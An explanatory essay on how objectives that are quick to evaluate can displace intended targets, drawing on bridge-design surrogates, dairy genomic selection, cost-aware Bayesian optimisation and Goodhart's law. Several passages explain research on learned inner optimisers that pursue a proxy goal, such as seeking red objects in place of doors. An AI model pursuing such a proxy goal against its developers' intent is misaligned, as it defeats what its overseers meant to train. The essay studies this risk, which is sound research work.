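# Why objectives that are cheap to evaluate can displace the intended target in optimisation and learning

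## What makes an objective cheap, and who pays for evaluating it

Optimisation is a search for whatever scores highest on some measure, such as the lightest safe bridge, the network weights that make the fewest mistakes or the organism that leaves the most descendants. The measure is often a stand-in for what people want, because the real target takes too long to compute, costs too much to test or is too hard to write down. Engineers make such substitutions deliberately, and mostly with success. Biologists describe something similar in animals, which pursue food and comfort where natural selection favours reproduction, and AI-safety researchers ask whether trained systems might also come to pursue stand-ins. In all these fields, the stand-in tends to take less time, money or effort to evaluate than the target, but it is harder to establish whether this is why it displaces the target.

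An engineer choosing the shape of a suspension-bridge deck wants the one with the highest flutter speed, the wind speed above which the wind and the deck's motion reinforce each other and the oscillations grow. The engineer can estimate this speed with a flow simulation, which takes a day per shape, or with an empirical formula, which takes a second and needs only the deck's dimensions, mass and natural frequencies. In 25 days of computer time, the engineer can simulate 25 shapes or run the formula on 2.16 million.

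Each shape is a *candidate*. The *target* is the wind speed at which the real deck would flutter, which the engineer means to increase. The formula's output is a *proxy*, a quantity the engineer optimises in place of the target. The *evaluation cost* is the time, computation, money or labour needed to score one candidate once, and the *budget* is the total evaluation cost the engineer can spend. Strictly, the simulation's output is also a proxy, since it too comes from a model of the wind, but it has a higher evaluation cost and is probably closer to the target.

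The invented figures are close to real ones. In *Framework for a simulation-based aerodynamic shape optimization of bridge decks*, Abbas, Kavrakov and colleagues (2022) studied the deck of the Lillebælt Suspension Bridge in Denmark, for which one flow simulation may take a few days. They varied two dimensions of the deck to get 25 sample shapes, simulated those, and fitted a smooth function to the results to predict the behaviour of shapes in between. An approximate model of a score that is slow to compute is called a *surrogate*. The gap is wider still in car design. *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention* (2026) reports that a full-vehicle crash simulation takes 10 to 15 hours on a computing cluster, while a trained neural surrogate takes 2.6 seconds on a single graphics processor.

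Simulating a bridge does not have to take long, however. Le Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, in *Automation in Dynamic Analysis and Generative Design*, simulated 410 train crossings on each of 10,000 railway bridges in about four days on one ordinary computer, or roughly 35 seconds a bridge. Computing time depends on how much of the physics the designer includes, and they kept it short by considering only single spans on simple supports and treating the trains as moving loads.

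The remaining term is *correlation*, written ρ, which measures how closely proxy and target move together over a stated set of candidates:

ρ = covariance(proxy, target) ÷ (standard deviation of proxy × standard deviation of target)

The correlation ρ runs from −1 to 1. A proxy can be wrong for every design and still correlate perfectly with the true values. If the formula puts every deck's flutter speed exactly 10 metres per second too low, ρ is 1 and the formula selects the same deck as the true speeds would. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026) makes the same point about cheap models with a systematic bias. A constant error does matter when designs must meet a fixed limit. One of the crash surrogates overestimated the space left for the occupant by 46 millimetres on average. If the error were the same for every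 car, the ranking would not change, but some designs that fall short of a fixed safety limit would pass.

The choice of stated set matters too. Abbas and colleagues note that slim decks usually flutter through a coupling of bending and twisting, while deeper, blunter ones may be prone to purely torsional flutter. A formula built for slim decks could therefore rank them well but rank deep ones badly. A low evaluation cost also doesn't automatically make up for a weak correlation. In the synthetic tests of *Applying Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Chemistry* (2024), cheap data helped only when the correlation was surprisingly high and the cost surprisingly low.

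### Where the cost falls

In the bridge case, the search procedure bears the computational load because it has to score every candidate it considers. Abbas and colleagues used a particle swarm, which moves a group of trial designs around the space of shapes and needs a new score for each one at every step. Training a neural network also requires repeated evaluation. Gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce its error, and it has to run the network on training examples before each step.

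Evaluating an objective also takes time and effort from the people who must specify what they want and then measure it. A railway operator wants a bridge that stays sound for decades, which nobody can observe at the design stage. *Accelerating the Serviceability-Based Design of Reinforced Concrete Rail Bridges under Geometric Uncertainties* (Achhab, Jehel and Gatuingt, 2025) uses the maximum tensile stress in the steel reinforcement as its criterion. That stress is directly related to the width of cracks, which affects durability. A faster computer would speed up the stress calculation, but it wouldn't shorten the time needed to observe whether the bridge lasts.

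A trained system may also use computation to evaluate a goal whenever it chooses an action. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Suppose the agent plans by imagining routes and checking where each one ends. Testing whether the endpoint is red may well take less computation than testing whether it is a door. The agent would save that computation on every route it compares, even after training.

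The work of evaluating an objective can be shifted from one place to another. Abbas and colleagues ran many days of simulation in advance so that their swarm could score designs with very little computation. A developer who wants a language model to give helpful answers can pay people to rate thousands of them, then train a second model to predict the ratings. The rating takes people a lot of effort, but afterwards the search can score each new answer quickly. The language model may still need a lot of computation to work out, in the middle of a conversation, what a rater would have thought.

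### Four meanings of "cheap"

An objective can be quick to compute, short to describe, easy to learn from data or easy for people to measure. It can have one of these properties without the others, but writers on the subject often treat one as a stand-in for another.

A one-line program can factor a 36-digit product of two 18-digit primes by trying every divisor in turn. It may need up to 10¹⁸ divisions, which would take about thirty-two years at a billion a second. A lookup table with the factors of every such number would answer at once but would be too large to store. Cleverer methods fall between these extremes. They finish quickly but take many more lines to write than the first program. A *length penalty*, which favours short programs, would therefore choose differently from a *time penalty*, which favours fast ones.

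Some measures charge for both. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) describes one of them, Levin complexity, which gives an output x the value

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log time(p) over all programs p that produce x

where |p| is the program's length in bits. The logarithm treats slow programs very leniently. In base 2, the thirty-two-year run adds only about 60 bits to the bill, less than eight characters of ordinary text. A measure can include running time and still work, for most purposes, as a length penalty.

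Length is also ambiguous, because it depends on the language of the description. A goal that takes pages to write in one programming language may be a single built-in command in another. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) concludes that any preference can be restated as a preference for short descriptions in a suitable language. The claim that training favours "simple" goals therefore has very little content unless the language is specified.

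An objective can be quick to check and short to describe, yet hard to learn. Checking a six-digit door code takes microseconds, and six digits describe it. But a learner who sees only which random attempts opened the door will need about a million attempts, on average, to see one succeed. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) measures this difficulty by the smallest number of examples that a given class of model needs, starting from random weights, to learn a feature to a set accuracy. The paper assumes that shortcuts are much easier to learn in this sense than chains of causal reasoning, so it is not evidence for that claim.

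*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) estimates a model's description length from the extra error the model makes on new data before it has seen enough examples to settle. A model that learns quickly therefore gets a short estimated description length, more or less by construction. We can't infer from this estimate how long the model takes to run.

Unlike the other kinds of easily evaluated objective, one that is easy for people to measure need not involve a computer. Passengers can tell the operator of a finished bridge within minutes whether a train ride over it was comfortable. The bridge's designer has to predict their comfort from the design, which is much harder, and Le Nguyen and colleagues say that it would need more detailed models than their moving loads.

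### Optimisers inside optimisers

A trained system can be confused with the search that produced it because, unlike a finished bridge, it may itself carry out a search. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser in this sense, even though it keeps water in a bottle, but the person who searched for a good design for it was.

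An *outer optimiser* is a process that selects among systems by their results, such as gradient descent or natural selection. If a system it selects also searches for good actions or plans, that system is an *inner optimiser*, and the goal it uses to rank its options is its *inner objective*. Hubinger and colleagues call these the base optimizer, mesa-optimizer and mesa-objective. In their maze examples, a system could solve one long maze by storing the list of correct turns, which is lengthy but needs no search, so the system would not be an inner optimiser. It would be one if it instead used a general path-finding program, which is short, takes longer to run and would also solve other mazes.

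The outer optimiser chooses weights θ to maximise Outer(π(θ)), where π(θ) is the system's policy, its rule for choosing actions. An ideal inner optimiser's policy is the one that maximises Inner(π). The inner objective affects the outer score only through the behaviour it produces. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things therefore get the same score as long as every door is red, unless one of them needs more computation to decide what to do.

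How often training produces inner optimisers is uncertain. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the conditions under which they arise were very poorly understood, and that without a precise general definition of "optimizer" it would be hard to tell whether a given network was one.

The phrase "learned optimizer" can also cause confusion. In most machine-learning papers it means a trained procedure that adjusts another network's weights, replacing the hand-written rules of gradient descent. *Learned update rule* is a safer name for that. Hubinger and colleagues use "learned optimization" in their title for a network that comes to search because searching helps with its task, whatever the task is. Evidence about learned update rules may suggest something about inner optimisers, but it is not evidence that any exist.

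### When cheapness does the selecting

Cheapness is a selection pressure only if cost changed which objective survived, even though a more expensive one fitted the target better. Many surviving objectives are cheap to evaluate, but that alone doesn't show that cost is why they survived. The test is whether a different objective would win if the same ones competed at equal cost.

Suppose now that one door in twenty in the maze is blue, and that the agent has a tenth of a second for each move. Checking a route for a door takes ten milliseconds and checking it for red takes one, so the door-seeker can compare 10 routes and the red-seeker 100. The red-seeker misses the occasional blue door but finds so many better routes that it reaches more doors overall, and the outer optimiser keeps it. Without the time limit the outer optimiser would have kept the door-seeker, so the red-seeker is selected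 because its objective is faster to evaluate. Hubinger and colleagues argue in general terms, without an experiment, that a time penalty might favour an inner optimiser with a proxy goal that would do worse than a better-aligned rival if the penalty were absent.

If the red-seeker still wins when time carries no penalty, something other than evaluation time explains the win. Every door in training may have been red, so that training could not distinguish the two goals and chance could have decided between them. There may be many more ways to build a red-seeker than a door-seeker. Or the door-seeker may never have been among the candidates, so it was never rejected. In all three cases the goal that is easier to evaluate would survive, and an observer who looked only at the survivor could not tell whether it was selected for being easier to evaluate.

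A deliberate approximation complicates the test, because an engineer who screens designs with a formula also picks the formula because it is quick to compute. The difference is that the engineer uses the formula to choose which designs to examine, and relies on a more accurate evaluation to choose which to build. The methods in the *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) keep the slower, more accurate model in use alongside the faster one to establish accuracy. For car aerodynamics, *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (2026) recommends using a surrogate to rank large batches of shapes, then running full simulations of the top few and of any design for which the surrogate's prediction is uncertain.

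That safeguard depends on how well the surrogate is checked. Achhab and colleagues set aside 50 simulations to test their surrogates, the best of which accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in steel stress after 150 training runs. They leave accuracy near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable designs to future work. Shukla, Redding and colleagues (2026) give a stronger warning in *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates*. Drag and heating depend on the air at a vehicle's surface, where only about one in 190 grid points lies in their three-dimensional model. A surrogate could therefore have a very low average error over the whole flow and still be badly wrong about drag and heating.

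Free evaluation does not fix mistakes in writing down a goal. If the engineer enters the deck's mass in the wrong unit, it only lets the search pursue the wrong thing faster. In machine learning, such mistakes can look the same from outside as a deliberate choice of an easier measure. Hubinger and colleagues use the name "outer alignment" for the problem of closing the gap between the objective that programmers specify and the one they intend. Some of that gap comes from slips and oversights. Some of it arises because the programmers knew what they wanted but lacked the resources to measure it and settled for something they could count, and only this part would close if measurement became free.

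## How speed trades against correlation with the target

Whether fast evaluation makes up for a weak correlation with the target depends mainly on whether the search selects once or in successive rounds, each building on the last.

### Picking a winner once

Suppose a search has budget B and each score costs c. It draws n = B/c candidates at random, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Measure the proxy and the target in standard deviations from their averages, and assume that they are jointly normal: each follows a bell curve, and the target values scatter evenly around a straight line when plotted against the proxy values. (Real scores often break this assumption at the extremes, where selection happens.) The target value T of any candidate then splits into two parts:

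T = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) · E

Here P is the candidate's proxy score, and E is a standard normal quantity, independent of P, that stands for everything about the target that the proxy misses. Keeping the candidate with the highest P raises P, on average, to m(n), the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It does nothing for E, which still averages zero. The chosen candidate therefore has

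expected target gain = ρ · m(n)

A search that scores the target directly has ρ = 1 and gains m(n), but with a much smaller n.

The expected maximum of n candidates grows very slowly, roughly as √(2 ln n). The best of 10 candidates lies 1.54 standard deviations above average. Doubling that distance takes nearly 600 candidates, and doubling it again takes more than a billion. Doubling the correlation with the target doubles the gain for the same number of candidates.

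In this example, each target score takes 100 units of time, each proxy score takes 1, and the proxy has a correlation of 0.6 with the target. The table gives the expected gain in standard deviations of the target. Its last column gives the break-even correlation, at which a proxy that takes 1 unit per score would do as well as direct scoring.

| Budget | Target scores | Gain from target | Proxy scores | Gain from proxy (ρ = 0.6) | Break-even ρ |
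|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.54 | 1,000 | 1.94 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.51 | 10,000 | 2.31 | 0.65 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 3.24 | 100,000 | 2.63 | 0.74 |

The proxy gives a larger expected gain than direct scoring at the smallest budget and a smaller one at the other two, although its speed and correlation are the same throughout. Its advantage is larger still at a budget of 100, where direct scoring can examine only one candidate, for an expected gain of zero, while the proxy can examine 100, for a gain of 1.50. As the budget grows, each extra candidate adds less to the expected gain, and the correlation the proxy needs to break even rises towards 1.

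Extra speed can't easily make up for a proxy's weak correlation with the target. To match direct scoring at a budget of 10,000, a proxy with a correlation of 0.6 would have to be about 400 times faster to evaluate than the target, instead of 100 times. At a budget of 100,000, it would have to be more than 15,000 times faster. In a single round of selection, speed therefore matters most when the budget is small, and a proxy that displaces the target in a small search may give worse results than direct scoring in a large one.

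Evaluation speed and correlation with the target are rarely independent in practice. A coarser simulation is faster but less accurate, so the designer has to choose how coarse to make it. *Speeding-up Evolutionary Algorithms to solve Black-Box Optimization Problems* (Echevarrieta, Arza and Pérez, 2023) automates that choice for algorithms that use scores only to rank candidates. The method compares rankings from approximate and full versions of the objective, and looks for the fastest approximation whose ranking still agrees well enough with the full one. It repeats this adjustment during the search. On some problems, the search reached the same quality in less than half the time.

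### Screening with the proxy and deciding with the target

In car aerodynamics, for example, an engineer can rank many designs with a fast model and fully evaluate only the best few. The same figures show how much this gains. With the same budget of 10,000, the engineer uses half to compute proxy scores for 5,000 candidates and the other half to compute target scores for the 50 with the best proxy scores, then keeps the candidate with the best target score.

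Those 50 are the top 1 per cent by proxy, and their proxy scores average about 2.66. Their target values therefore average about 0.6 × 2.66, or 1.60. The 50 still differ in ways the proxy doesn't measure, so their target values have a standard deviation of about 0.82. The best of 50 normal draws lies about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, so the best of the 50 has a target value of about 1.60 + 0.82 × 2.25, or 3.45.

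That beats the proxy alone (2.31), direct scoring alone (2.51), and even direct scoring with ten times the budget (3.24). The exact division matters fairly little, since scoring 1,000 candidates by proxy and 90 by target, or 9,000 by proxy and 10 by target, would still yield between 3.1 and 3.3. At a budget of 1,000, splitting the budget equally gives about 2.5, also well ahead of either objective used alone.

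Screening also helps when a proxy is too weak to use alone. If the correlation were only 0.3, choosing purely by proxy would gain 1.16, less than half the gain from direct scoring. Using the same proxy in the 5,000-and-50 scheme would gain about 2.95. The scheme starts to outperform direct scoring at a correlation of only about 0.1.

Even if a proxy is a hundred times faster to evaluate than the target, that is little reason to abandon the target altogether. If there is time to evaluate the target a few dozen times, it is usually worth doing so at the end. A fast proxy is more dangerous when this final check is missing, which happens when nobody can score the target in time or when the selection process receives only the proxy's scores.

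### When each round builds on the last

Much selection isn't a single contest. A breeder picks the best animals, mates them and picks again among their young, and the starting point moves up each time. Animal breeders predict the pace of this with the breeder's equation:

response per year = i · r · σ / L

The selection intensity i is how many standard deviations the chosen parents are above the average on the breeder's estimate. The accuracy r is the correlation between that estimate and the animal's true breeding value, the part of its merit that it passes on. The genetic standard deviation σ measures how much the animals differ in breeding value, and L is the generation interval, the average age of parents when their young are born.

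The top of the fraction has the same form as the one-shot formula. The accuracy r corresponds to ρ, and i corresponds to m(n), except that a breeder keeps a group of parents rather than one winner. Only the division by L is new. A cheaper test lets the breeder examine more animals, but this raises i slowly. Going from 1,000 candidates to 2,000 raises the expected maximum by about 6 per cent. A test that gives results sooner can shorten L, and halving L doubles the yearly response.

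Suppose that waiting for a bull's daughters to produce milk gives an accuracy of 0.9 and a generation interval of seven years, while a test at birth gives an accuracy of 0.7 and an interval of two and a half years. (The accuracies are invented, but the intervals are close to real ones.) With i and σ unchanged, the early test gives more than twice the progress per year (0.7/2.5 = 0.28, against 0.9/7 = 0.13). It would match the slower method with an accuracy of only 0.32. If a proxy could shorten the whole cycle a hundredfold, it would need just one hundredth of the target's accuracy to produce the same progress per year, compared with between 0.47 and 0.74 in the one-shot table.

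This makes repeated selection much more favourable to fast proxies, and the break-even point doesn't rise with the budget. But the calculation assumes that the accuracy and the genetic variation stay the same across generations, and selection can change both.

### What faster selection did to dairy cattle

Bulls give no milk, so dairy breeders used to judge them by their daughters, which meant waiting years for the daughters to grow up and calve. Genomic selection replaces the wait with a prediction from a calf's DNA markers, based on data from many animals whose markers and performance are known. Guinan (2021), in *Changes in Genetic Trends and Herd Statistics for Dairy Cattle*, dates the first official genomic evaluations of US Holsteins to January 2009. By 2012, young bulls with a genomic evaluation accounted for more than half of all artificial-insemination matings.

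Genomic prediction is less accurate than a test on daughters, as *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* acknowledges, but it is available much earlier. Breeders accepted a weaker correlation with the target in return for a shorter breeding cycle.

García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, measured the result in the US national database. The average age of bulls' fathers fell from about 7 years to less than 2.5, and that of bulls' mothers from about 4 to nearly 2.5. Yearly genetic gains rose by roughly 50 to 100 per cent for milk, fat and protein yield.

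They also report the selection differential, which is how far the chosen parents exceed the average and corresponds to the numerator of the breeder's equation. It stayed fairly stable for the yield traits, rising modestly in the later years. Most of the extra progress in yield must therefore have come from the shorter interval, much as the equation predicts.

García-Ruiz and colleagues calculated these gains with a model of the four routes. According to Guinan, the model assumes a closed population, so it describes elite breeding herds better than commercial farms, which buy semen from elsewhere, and it predicts faster progress. The gains on an ordinary farm may have been smaller. Even so, Cole's *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement* reports broadly similar figures for US Holstein bulls, with the rate of gain almost doubling for protein and rising by about half for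 fat.

French results fit the simple equation less neatly. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) compared bulls of three breeds before and after the change to genomic selection. Generation intervals fell by a factor of 2 in Holsteins, 1.9 in Normandes and 1.7 in Montbéliardes, and yearly gains rose by 33, 71 and 50 per cent respectively. Halving the interval would have raised the Holstein gain by 100 per cent if nothing else had changed. Taken at face value, the equation implies that the gain per generation fell by about a third in Holsteins and by roughly a tenth in the other two breeds. The equation describes a steady state, so part of the shortfall may only reflect populations still in transition.

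Shorter cycles can reduce accuracy directly. *Stochastic simulations to optimize genomic selection for laying hens* reports that accuracy fell when the generation interval was cut from 60 weeks to 30. With the shorter interval, predictions relied more on records from earlier generations, whose members were less closely related to the birds under selection, and fewer birds of the same generation had records.

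The generation interval also has a biological minimum, which Cole thinks dairy cattle are nearing, because animals can't breed before they mature and young bulls already give less and poorer semen. This limits the pace of selection, but it doesn't mean that genetic variation has run out. Cole and Null, in *Limits to selection in U.S. dairy cattle*, put the current Holstein interval at 2.2 years and count about seven generations since genomic evaluation began. They estimate that an animal combining the best existing chromosomes would have a genetic value for milk 2.6 times that of the best Holstein on record.

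### What happened to the other traits

A faster cycle speeds up every genetic change that selection causes, including changes nobody wanted. If a trait is left out of the breeding goal, it still moves with the traits that breeders select:

response per year in the neglected trait = i · r · g · σₙ / L

where g is the genetic correlation between the neglected trait and the selected one, and σₙ is the genetic standard deviation of the neglected trait. When g is negative the neglected trait gets worse, and halving L doubles the rate of decline.

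Cattle showed this pattern long before genomics. Researchers at the University of Minnesota kept one line of Holsteins without genetic selection from 1964 and bred another for high milk yield. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* reports that milk yield and fertility stayed level in the unselected line, while yield rose and fertility fell in the selected line. The same happened nationally between 1964 and 2004, when the average US Holstein's yearly milk yield rose by 79 per cent and cows came to need about 30 days longer to conceive. Because the two lines shared barns and management, the comparison is good evidence that selection for milk caused the decline in fertility.

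After genomic selection was introduced in US Holsteins, García-Ruiz and colleagues found that genetic trends in fertility, lifespan and udder health went from near zero to strongly favourable, with yearly gains three to four times as large as before. These traits have low heritability, meaning that genes explain only a small part of the differences between animals, so a few records per animal are a poor guide to its breeding value. Genomic prediction pools records from a very large population, which let breeders select effectively for traits that had been eroding. The before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of genomic prediction from other changes in breeding programmes over the same years, but it does rule out the simple explanation that faster selection ruined Holstein fertility.

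Other breeds have done less well. Milk SA's *Changes in genetic trends in US dairy cattle*, a summary of a study of five breeds, reports that fertility was falling in most of them. In Jerseys it had fallen steadily since 1975, so genomic selection cannot have started the decline there. The average inbreeding coefficient in North American Holsteins also rose, from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016. It was estimated from long stretches of DNA that an animal inherited in identical copies from both parents.

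How a trait fares seems to depend on whether farmers record it and breeders include it in the selection index, the weighted sum of traits they use to rank animals. Misztal and Lourenco (2024), in *Potential negative effects of genomic selection*, argue that widely recorded fitness traits can improve under genomic selection while unrecorded or sparsely recorded ones deteriorate faster. Farmers used to offset some of the damage with better feeding, housing and care, but those improvements don't speed up when genetic change does.

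Misztal and Lourenco's slides, *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, give only weak evidence of actual harm in dairy cattle. They list short teats, higher calf mortality and greater sensitivity to heat, all from informal industry reports. Misztal and Lourenco expect more trouble in pigs and chickens, where good records are scarcer. Cattle have roughly one fertility record for every performance record, whereas pigs have about one for every 15 and laying hens one for every 200. In their worked example for pigs, one generation of selection gains 0.65 standard deviations in growth and 0.02 in the number of piglets born dead.

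Firmer evidence shows that selection can also change the correlations on which the index relies. *Estimation of heritabilities and genetic correlations by time slices using predictivity* describes results from a commercial pig population under genomic selection. Within a few years, the heritability of a growth trait halved and its negative correlation with a fitness trait became 50 per cent stronger. An index built on the old figures would then overestimate the gains from selection.

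The cattle example therefore involves both the time needed to evaluate animals and the money needed to record their traits. Evaluating young animals faster shortened the breeding cycle and sped up selection for the traits the index rewarded. Those traits depended partly on what farmers could afford to record. Fertility benefited from the faster cycle once enough farms measured it, but a trait that nobody measures has no such protection.

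### Why value per unit of cost can mislead

So far, every candidate has taken the same time to score under a given objective, but often some take much longer than others. An engineer tuning a neural network has to train each version to find out how well it works, and larger versions take longer to train. A search that takes evaluation time into account may therefore drift towards candidates that are quick to test, even though the objective is the same for all of them.

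Bayesian optimisation is a common method for such problems. It fits a statistical model to the scores obtained so far and uses the model's predictions, including their uncertainty, to choose what to score next. A popular rule picks the candidate with the largest *expected improvement*:

EI(x) = expected value of max(f(x) − best score so far, 0)

where f(x) is the unknown score of candidate x. This takes no account of cost. The usual correction divides by it, and picks the candidate with the highest EI(x)/c(x), the expected improvement per unit of cost.

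The ratio is sensible in some problems, such as filling a bag of limited capacity with valuable items, where a traveller can take them in order of value per unit of weight. *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs* (Astudillo, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) points out that this kind of rule secures at least half of the best possible value in such packing problems, because the values of the items add up. Values don't add up in a search for the best design, since a hundred mediocre designs are worth no more than the best of them.

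They prove that the rule of dividing by cost can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy. For any factor, there is a problem in which the best policy gains more than that many times as much as the rule does. The proof uses high-cost candidates whose scores vary widely and low-cost candidates whose scores vary little, and a small example shows why this is enough.

Suppose an optimiser has 100 units of evaluation time and a best score so far of 0. One candidate takes 100 units to evaluate, and its score is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 50. A hundred others take 1 unit each, and their scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because each mean equals the best score so far, the expected improvement is about 0.4 standard deviations, or 20 for the slow candidate and 0.4 for each fast one. Per unit of time, this is 0.2 for the slow candidate and 0.4 for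 a fast one, so a rule that maximises expected improvement per unit of time evaluates a fast candidate first. That leaves 99 units, too few to evaluate the slow candidate. Evaluating all the fast candidates brings an expected gain of about 2.5, compared with 20 for the slow one. If the time budget, the number of fast candidates, and the slow candidate's evaluation time and standard deviation are all ten times larger, the rule's expected gain is about 3.2, compared with 200 for the slow candidate.

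Ignoring cost can fail just as badly, according to the same theorem. If the cheap candidates' scores vary almost as widely as the expensive one's, plain expected improvement still picks the expensive candidate, because its expected improvement is slightly higher. That uses the whole budget for a gain of 0.4 standard deviations, when a hundred cheap evaluations would have gained about 2.5. Both rules account only for the next evaluation, not for what the rest of the budget could achieve. Astudillo and colleagues propose a rule that plans several evaluations ahead within the remaining budget, and in their experiments it outperformed the existing ones.

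Something similar to the theorem's worst case also happens in ordinary tuning. In *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Perrone and colleagues (2020) tested the rules on 20 problems, using five kinds of machine-learning model on each of four datasets. Dividing by cost did worse than ignoring cost on nine of the 20.

Lee and colleagues closely examined one failure, involving a model that classifies new cases by comparing them with their nearest neighbours in the data. The best settings were among the slowest to test, so dividing expected improvement by evaluation time steered the search away from them. In a version with 400 seconds of computing time and three evaluations running at once, this rule tested 142 settings against 83 for plain expected improvement, but finished with a slightly higher error (0.056 against 0.055). They conclude that the ratio is likely to do well only when the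 best candidates are fairly quick to evaluate, which nobody knows in advance.

Their remedy, *cost-cooling*, makes cost count for less as the money runs out:

EI(x) / c(x)^α, where α = remaining budget ÷ budget left after the initial evaluations

During the search, α falls from 1, where the rule divides by the full evaluation time, to 0, where evaluation time has no effect. The search therefore favours quick candidates early, when it has little data, and is more likely to test slow ones later. Lee and colleagues' full method also spends the first eighth of the budget on quick candidates spread widely over the space of settings. On the nearest-neighbour problem, it reached an error of 0.048 with only 77 evaluations. Cost-cooling by itself is not guaranteed to beat both older rules, though Lee and colleagues say it usually beats at least one of them.

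The Gittins index, an older idea from the mathematics of sequential choice, avoids the ratio altogether. It requires an exchange rate λ between cost and score, which states how much improvement would justify one more unit of spending. The index of a candidate is the number g that satisfies

expected value of max(f(x) − g, 0) = λ · c(x)

g is the best-so-far score at which evaluating the candidate would only just be worth its cost. The rule evaluates the candidate with the highest index. In the example above, with λ at 0.01, each cheap candidate has an index of about 1.9 and the expensive one has an index of about 83, so the rule starts with the expensive candidate, which was passed over when choosing by the ratio.

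The index also determines when the search stops, which is as soon as the best score so far exceeds the index of every remaining candidate. If the expensive candidate scores 10, the search ends, because no cheap candidate has an index near that. If it scores −10, the search continues through the cheap candidates for as long as the exchange rate justifies their cost. This procedure is optimal when the costs are known, the scores are independent, and each evaluation's cost counts against the result instead of coming out of a fixed budget. Bayesian optimisation usually violates the independence condition because it uses each score to predict others, so the index is a well-motivated approximation there.

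## Why a measured correlation can fail under selection

A correlation describes the candidates it was measured on, and a search may select a candidate quite unlike any of them. Suppose the bridge engineer compares the one-second formula with simulations of 25 decks and finds a high correlation. If the formula's scores follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of the 25 lies about two standard deviations above average. The engineer then runs the formula on 2.16 million shapes and takes the top one, which lies about five standard deviations above average, far beyond any deck in the simulations.

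The gap grows as the search scores more candidates. With a slower formula, the engineer could only have chosen among shapes much like the original 25. A proxy that is quick to compute allows stronger selection, which takes the search further from the candidates on which anyone checked the proxy.

The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, *Goodhart's law*, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Neither version specifies when this happens or how much harm it does. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that respond differently to stronger selection.

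### Noise, extremes, causes and gaming

Noise is the mildest reason a measured correlation can fail under selection. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best, because ability also depends on much else. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *regressional* Goodhart and point out that it occurs with any inexact measure. The one-shot formula, ρ · m(n), already accounts for it, since the target gains less than the proxy but keeps gaining as selection gets stronger.

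*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the relationship between the proxy and the target changes at high proxy scores. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design speed, so a link between readings and damage that holds in ordinary weather fails in a storm. The relationship can also change because the proxy is a simplification, such as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Simplifying often makes a proxy easy to evaluate, which lets the search reach the region where the simplification fails.

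A *causal* failure requires someone to intervene. A school that admits pupils with high mathematics marks will probably get pupils who know more mathematics, but a teacher who raises the marks of pupils already in the class does not increase their knowledge, because marks reflect knowledge without causing it.

In the *adversarial* case, other people change their behaviour in response to the measure. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before.

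The number of evaluations matters most when a correlation fails because of noise or extreme values. People can defeat a measure by altering marks or breeding cobras for a bounty, however much effort the measure takes to evaluate.

### How the tail of the error decides the outcome

Even when noise is the only problem, harder selection does not always pay. The outcome depends on the tail of the error, or how quickly large errors become rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as a sum:

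proxy = target + error

The next question is how raising a threshold on the proxy score changes the average target value of the candidates above it. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

In the table below, the target is standard normal and the error is independent of it, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The light-tailed error is normal. The heavy-tailed error follows a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same standard deviation, which makes very large errors much more common. The correlation between proxy and target over all candidates is therefore 0.71 in both columns.

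| Candidates kept, by proxy score | Average target, light-tailed error | Average target, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 10 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Top 1 in 100 | 1.88 | 1.22 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 2.80 | 0.24 |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.50 | 0.05 |

Suppose a proxy becomes a hundred times faster to evaluate, so that a search that used to keep the best 1 in 100 candidates can keep the best 1 in 10,000. With light-tailed error, the average target value of the selected candidates rises from 1.88 to 2.80. With heavy-tailed error, the average falls from 1.22 to 0.24, so the faster search loses most of the gain.

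A proxy score of 6 can come from a good candidate, a large error or some of each. When the true value and the error are both normally distributed, the most likely combination is a value of 3 and an error of 3, because a 6 from either one alone is much rarer. With the heavy-tailed error, an ordinary candidate with an error near 6 is several times more likely than a value of 3 with an error of 3.

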